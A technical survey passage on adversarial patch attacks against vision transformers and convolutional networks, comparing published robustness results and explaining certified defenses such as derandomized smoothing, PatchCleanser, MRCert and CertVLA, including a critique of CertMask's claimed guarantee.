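Some kinds of model may resist patches better than others without special training. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 combine each pixel with its near neighbors and take in wider areas layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of squares, usually 16 pixels wide, and uses attention to combine information from all of them in every layer. For each square, attention compares a list of numbers called a *query* with a *key* from every square, giving each pair a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and replaces the square's description with the weighted average of all the descriptions.

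Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to small changes across the whole image. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, got the same result, with the transformer DeiT-S 18.7 points ahead of ResNet-50. They then let the attack change a single grid square, 1/196 of the image, by any amount. DeiT-S then classified 6.3% of images correctly and ResNet-50 24.0%.

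Which model does better depends on the strength of the change. When Fu and colleagues limited each pixel in the square to a change of 8/255, DeiT-S was ahead again, 66.8% to 51.2%, but at a limit of 128/255 it was behind, 14.5% to 24.6%. Spreading the altered pixels thinly over many squares also favored the transformer. The early studies and the patch studies don't really contradict each other, because a patch is a strong change concentrated in a small area.

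Differences in training can also distort such comparisons, so Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with the same settings. One adversarial square fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. ResNet-50 was more vulnerable to ordinary damage such as noise. With 96 of the 196 squares damaged, it made errors on 18.2% of images, compared with 7.4% for DeiT-small.

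Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to a damaged square but far too much to an adversarial one. Their evidence is decent. Flattening the attention weights made transformers more robust, and a Mixer network, which also splits the image into a grid but has no attention, was fooled only 31.4% of the time. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local areas, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

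But their patch filled exactly one grid square. When they placed it at random, so it could straddle several squares, the rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still worse than ResNet. A finished patch lost almost all its effect when shifted by one pixel but kept some when shifted by exactly one grid square. An attacker can't control a printed patch's position in the camera image to the pixel, so the figures for aligned patches overstate the danger from physical patches of this size.

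Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found an even larger gap. With a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner, the transformer ViT-B got 0.1% of images right and ResNet-50 49.0%. They argue that standard attacks had made transformers look safer than they are. When one score is far above the rest, it takes nearly all the weight, and small changes to the scores then have almost no effect. The gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the descriptions, so an ordinary attack mostly ignored attention. Their attack adds a term that raises the scores themselves:

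$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k_{\text{patch}}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here q_j is the query of square j, k_patch is the key of the patch's square, n is the number of queries and d is the length of each list. The full attack combines such terms across layers. A version aimed at the query that gathers evidence for the final answer cut ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Adding only momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent, cut it to 3.1%, so much of the earlier apparent robustness came from weak optimization of the attack.

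The corner position probably exaggerates the difference between the two models. Gu and colleagues found that patches fool ResNets mostly when they are near the center of the image, while position hardly matters for DeiT. Training also affects robustness. DeiT-B, which has the same basic design as ViT-B but was trained differently, kept 13.1% accuracy under the attack that left ViT-B with 0.1%.

### Benchmarks with ready-made patches

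Making a new patch for every model takes a lot of computation, so some researchers reuse a fixed set. *ImageNet-Patch* consists of 10 patches, each for a different target class, pasted onto 5,000 images at random angles and positions. Each patch is 50 pixels wide and covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Its creators optimized the patches against three convolutional networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) and tested them on 127 models. Models trained on much more data kept the highest accuracy. Models trained to resist adversarial examples almost never output the target class, but their accuracy fell about as much as ordinary models' did.

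Transformers lose much less accuracy to these patches than convolutional networks do. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found that ViT-B/16's accuracy dropped only from 85.1% to 82.7%, while ResNet-50's dropped from 82.7% to 60.9%.

| Test | Patch | Made against | Transformer accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | one grid square, chosen for its influence | the tested model | 6.3% | 24.0% |
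| Gu and colleagues (images both models got right) | one grid square | the tested model | 38.5% | 69.4% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 16 pixels, corner | the tested model | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| Kumar and Agarwal | 50 pixels, random position | three convolutional networks | 82.7% | 60.9% |

The last patch has almost ten times the area of the others but harms the transformer least. It was optimized against convolutional networks, one of them a smaller relative of ResNet-50, so the test measures how well the patch transfers to other models. It provides little evidence of how a transformer would fare against an attacker who had its parameters.

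The transfer rate also depends on conditions such as image noise. When Kumar and Agarwal added impulse noise (random extreme pixels), ResNet-50 output the patch's target class for 30.3% of images, up from 7.0% without the noise. Noise alone would rarely produce that class, so the noise seems to make the patches more effective.

APRICOT (2020), by Braunegg and colleagues, uses photographs of printed patches to test object detectors. Zheng and colleagues report that it has 60 patches and 1,011 images, and criticize it for not sorting the patches by the detector they were made for. Zheng and colleagues' own 94 patches are white-box attacks on the detectors but, like APRICOT's, are fixed in advance rather than adapted to each defense.

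Suppose a fixed patch p₀ fools a model on some image. An attacker who is free to choose any patch of that size can fool the model on the same image, if only by using p₀. So, averaged over images,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{p}\, \mathbf{1}(\text{correct with } p)\Big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{correct with } p_0)\big]$$

where **1** equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy on a fixed patch is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against an adaptive attacker, and the two ViT-B results in the table show how loose it can be. An adaptive attack usually gives a tighter upper bound, but a better attack could always lower it further. A lower bound requires a proof.

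## Defenses with a proof: certified patch robustness

A certified defense supplies such a lower bound. For each test image, a program tries to prove that the defended model will answer correctly whatever patch an attacker adds. The usual threat model allows one square patch of a stated size, with any content and in any position, and assumes that the attacker knows the model's parameters and every detail of the defense. The guarantee also covers any shape that fits inside the square.

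*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. If g is the defended model and y the correct label, then

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{p,\,l}\, \mathbf{1}\big(g(A(p,x,l)) = y\big)\Big] $$

The right-hand side is accuracy against a perfect attacker, which is usually impossible to compute. If certified accuracy is 60%, no future attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy on that test set below 60%. The other 40% of images may be vulnerable, or the proof method may be too weak to certify them.

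### Limiting what a patch can reach

After breaking two earlier defenses, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified one, using *interval bound propagation*. Their program checks every possible patch position, one at a time. It lets each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps every other pixel at its original value. It then passes these ranges through the network to calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron can reach. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its range is −3 to 2. The proof succeeds for that position if the lowest possible score for the right class is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other class.

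The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because the method combines extreme values that no single patch could produce together. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the ranges narrow, which takes a lot of computation. A 32-pixel patch fits into a 224-pixel image in 37,249 positions, and *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) lists the method as computationally infeasible on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel-wide images in 10 classes, it reports that the method has 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.8% certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image.

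*Derandomized smoothing*, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, shows the classifier only one narrow strip of the image at a time. Each strip's prediction counts as a vote, and the class with the most votes is the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, give the condition for a proof:

$$v_y \;>\; \max_{c \neq y} v_c + 2\Delta$$

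Here v_c is the number of votes for class c, and Δ is the largest number of strips that a patch can touch. The factor of 2 is needed because a switched vote takes one from the right class and gives one to a rival. Suppose a strip 19 pixels wide starts at every column of a 224-pixel image, wrapping around at the edge. A 32-pixel patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. With 150 votes for "banana" and 40 for "toaster", the worst patch still leaves "banana" ahead by 100 to 90.

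Recognizing an object from a strip is hard, so clean accuracy on ImageNet is only 44.4%. Salman and colleagues later used vision transformers to classify the strips. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists their method at 69.3% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy for 32-pixel patches.

PatchGuard (2021), an earlier defense from Xiang's group, uses networks with small *receptive fields*, meaning that each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the defense masks those that look suspicious. But each feature also carries less information, which again lowers clean accuracy.

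### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, because it masks the image and leaves the network alone. It uses a *covering mask set*, chosen so that every allowed patch position lies wholly under at least one mask. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. On a 224-pixel image, a patch covering 2% of the area is 32 pixels wide. A 6-by-6 grid of masks then needs a spacing of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide, each of which hides 8% of the image.

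Neighboring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so usually only one of the 36 hides the whole patch. The attacker might control the other 35 predictions, and a simple majority vote would be useless. PatchCleanser therefore works in two rounds:

1. The program makes 36 predictions, each with one mask on the image. If they all agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't, the program takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, keeps it in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the prediction never changes, it returns that label.
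3. If no mask passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

Suppose a sticker turns "banana" into "toaster" under 35 masks, and the remaining mask hides the sticker. The prediction under that mask is "banana", and it stays "banana" under every second mask because the sticker is already hidden. If the sticker had also produced "cat" under one of the other masks, "cat" would fail the test, since one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores "banana".

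The proof needs one condition, *two-mask correctness*. On the clean image x, the classifier F must give the right label under every pair of masks:

$$F(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the masks blank out their part of the image, and i = j gives a single mask. Now let an attacker add any patch. Some mask m* hides it completely, and under m* the patched image is identical to the clean one. A wrong answer would have to come from one of the three steps:

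- If all the one-mask predictions agree, they agree with the prediction under m*, which is right.
- If a mask passes the second round, its label survived the addition of m*. With m* in place the prediction is right, so that label is right too.
- If the program falls back on a wrong majority, m* must have been among the masks that differed from it. But m* would have passed the second round, because every pair that includes m* gives the right label, so the program would never have reached the fallback.

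The argument doesn't depend on the patch's content, so a cleverer attack can't defeat it. To certify an image, a program checks 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks, which takes 666 predictions. In normal use, an image needs only 36 predictions if the first round agrees.

| Defense on ImageNet, 2% patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
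| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same transformer without a defense gets 84.8% right, so the defense lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with this transformer is higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy. The choice of classifier explains only part of this advantage, because PatchCleanser certifies twice as many images as PatchGuard even with a ResNet.

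A weaker guarantee is easier to prove. Minority Reports, a masking defense from 2020, is designed to guarantee only that an attack will raise an alarm. Xiang and colleagues got up to 74.3% certified accuracy with it by this weaker standard. But an attacker can trigger alarms constantly, which makes the defense of little use in a car with no driver to respond to them.

### CertMask's higher figure

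*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy for the same patch size with only one round of masking. It uses more, smaller masks, so that six masks each hide any given patch completely. If the predictions disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the program returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

The paper's four theorems are about how many masks it takes to cover every position. None of them proves that the vote gives the right answer, and it can give a wrong one. For example, six of 20 masks might hide the patch and give the correct answer, "banana". A proof has to allow for any result from the other 14. If one of them also gives "banana" and 13 give "toaster", the count is 7 to 13. No class has exactly six votes, so the program returns "toaster", even if the classifier was right under every mask on the clean image.

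This might happen without any effort by the attacker. For a 2% patch, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks, only 5 to 8 pixels apart. Many of these masks hide all but a thin edge of the patch, which probably stops the patch from working. The right label would then often get more than six votes and still lose to "toaster" by a wide margin.

A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the classifier outputs "toaster" with each of the six masks that cover some distant position. A photograph of a toaster with a patch in that position could produce the same votes, so no rule based on these votes alone can be right in both cases. PatchCleanser needs its second round to distinguish the two cases.

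The reported figures appear to be the share of images that the classifier gets right under every single mask. For 3% patches, they fall from 78.6% when one mask covers each position to 74.0% when six do, as expected if each additional mask is another chance to fail. Lyu and colleagues report no attacks on the defense that might have exposed the flaw. They kept the same rule and theorems in the version that the AI conference AAAI published in March 2026.

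The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower bound. The best earlier result cited for a transformer is 64.9%, from a classifier trained with a masking method called Greedy Cutout. CertMask's claim to save computation is also doubtful at this setting, since it makes 1,176 predictions per image, while PatchCleanser makes at most 666.

### Larger patches, more patches and computing time

PatchCleanser's operator has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold for larger patches. Raising the maximum lowers certified accuracy because it requires larger masks. With 36 masks, certified accuracy on ImageNet is 46.1% for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image. In the second case, each mask hides about a third of the image.

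Letting the attacker choose the patch's shape also lowers the share of images that can be certified. For any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 49.8% of 500 test images, compared with 68.2% for squares. They certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. With two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks, and a set of 36 masks has 82,251 such combinations.

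In its most accurate setting, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. PatchCURE, which Xiang's group published in 2024, gives operators more control over the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues tested PatchCURE for *MRCert*, it had 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy for 32-pixel patches.

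### When a mask hides what matters

Two-mask correctness is a reasonable requirement for objects that stay recognizable with part of them missing, but traffic signs often don't. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, it certified 1.7% of images for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50.

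Masks at the border raised the small network's error rate only to about 3%, but the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Under an attack on the undefended ResNet-50, PatchCleanser even lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defense's own masks, with extra weight on the center. The proof still holds because it applies to any classifier. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50, and ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose to 85.7%. Its clean accuracy with the defense fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They trained each network only once, tested 2,000 images, and don't report how many speed-limit signs passed after the new training.

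No training method can remove the limit entirely. If repainting a patch-sized area turns a 30 sign into an 80 sign, each image is a patched version of the other. A defense that certifies "30" for the first image must also answer "30" for the second, which is wrong.

### Inputs that already carry a patch

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean, labeled test images. It estimates how well a system will perform on similar images, but an operator with a new camera image has no label for it and doesn't know whether it already contains a patch.

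The operator can replace the label with the model's own answer and check whether every two-mask prediction matches it. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for an image PatchCleanser would certify when clean, this check always fails once a patch has fooled the model. For example, the model answers "toaster" for a patched photo of a banana, but answers "banana" when a mask hides the patch. PatchCleanser still returns "banana", but the operator has no certificate for that answer.

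MRCert can issue a certificate for a patched input. It looks for a mask under which the prediction stays the same no matter which three further masks the program adds. The test needs this many masks because the certificate has to hold for every image that differs from the input by one patch, which includes images with a second patch as well as the clean original.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the images where the patch fooled the undefended model, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%. The trade-off is lower certified accuracy on clean images. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert reached 39.5%, compared with PatchCURE's 53.4%. The certificate holds only if the input has at most one patch, and it guarantees only the answer that the defense would give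 for the clean image, which may be wrong.

### From labels to robot movements

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also applies double masking to the vision-language-action models that control robots. Movement commands are continuous numbers, so predictions under different masks almost never match exactly. *CertVLA* requires them to be close instead, and sets a tolerance by measuring how much each pair of masks changes the command on unattacked runs. It certifies a command made under one mask only if the command stays within the tolerance under every second mask. One of the second masks hides the patch, so a certified command is close to one the model would give with the patch hidden.

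Being close to such a command doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. To guarantee that, Lu and colleagues must also assume that any run made up of such commands succeeds. Their certified success rates count runs under particular attacks in which the robot succeeded and every command passed. Another patch might leave fewer such runs, so these rates, unlike certified accuracy, are not lower bounds.

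In simulated patch attacks, the average certified rate ranged from 61.75% to 94% across four models. In ten trials with a real robot arm, the success rate was 90% without a patch, 40% with one, and 60% with both the patch and the defense. Every command passed in only half of the successful defended trials. With so few trials, the improvement from 40% to 60% could easily be due to chance.
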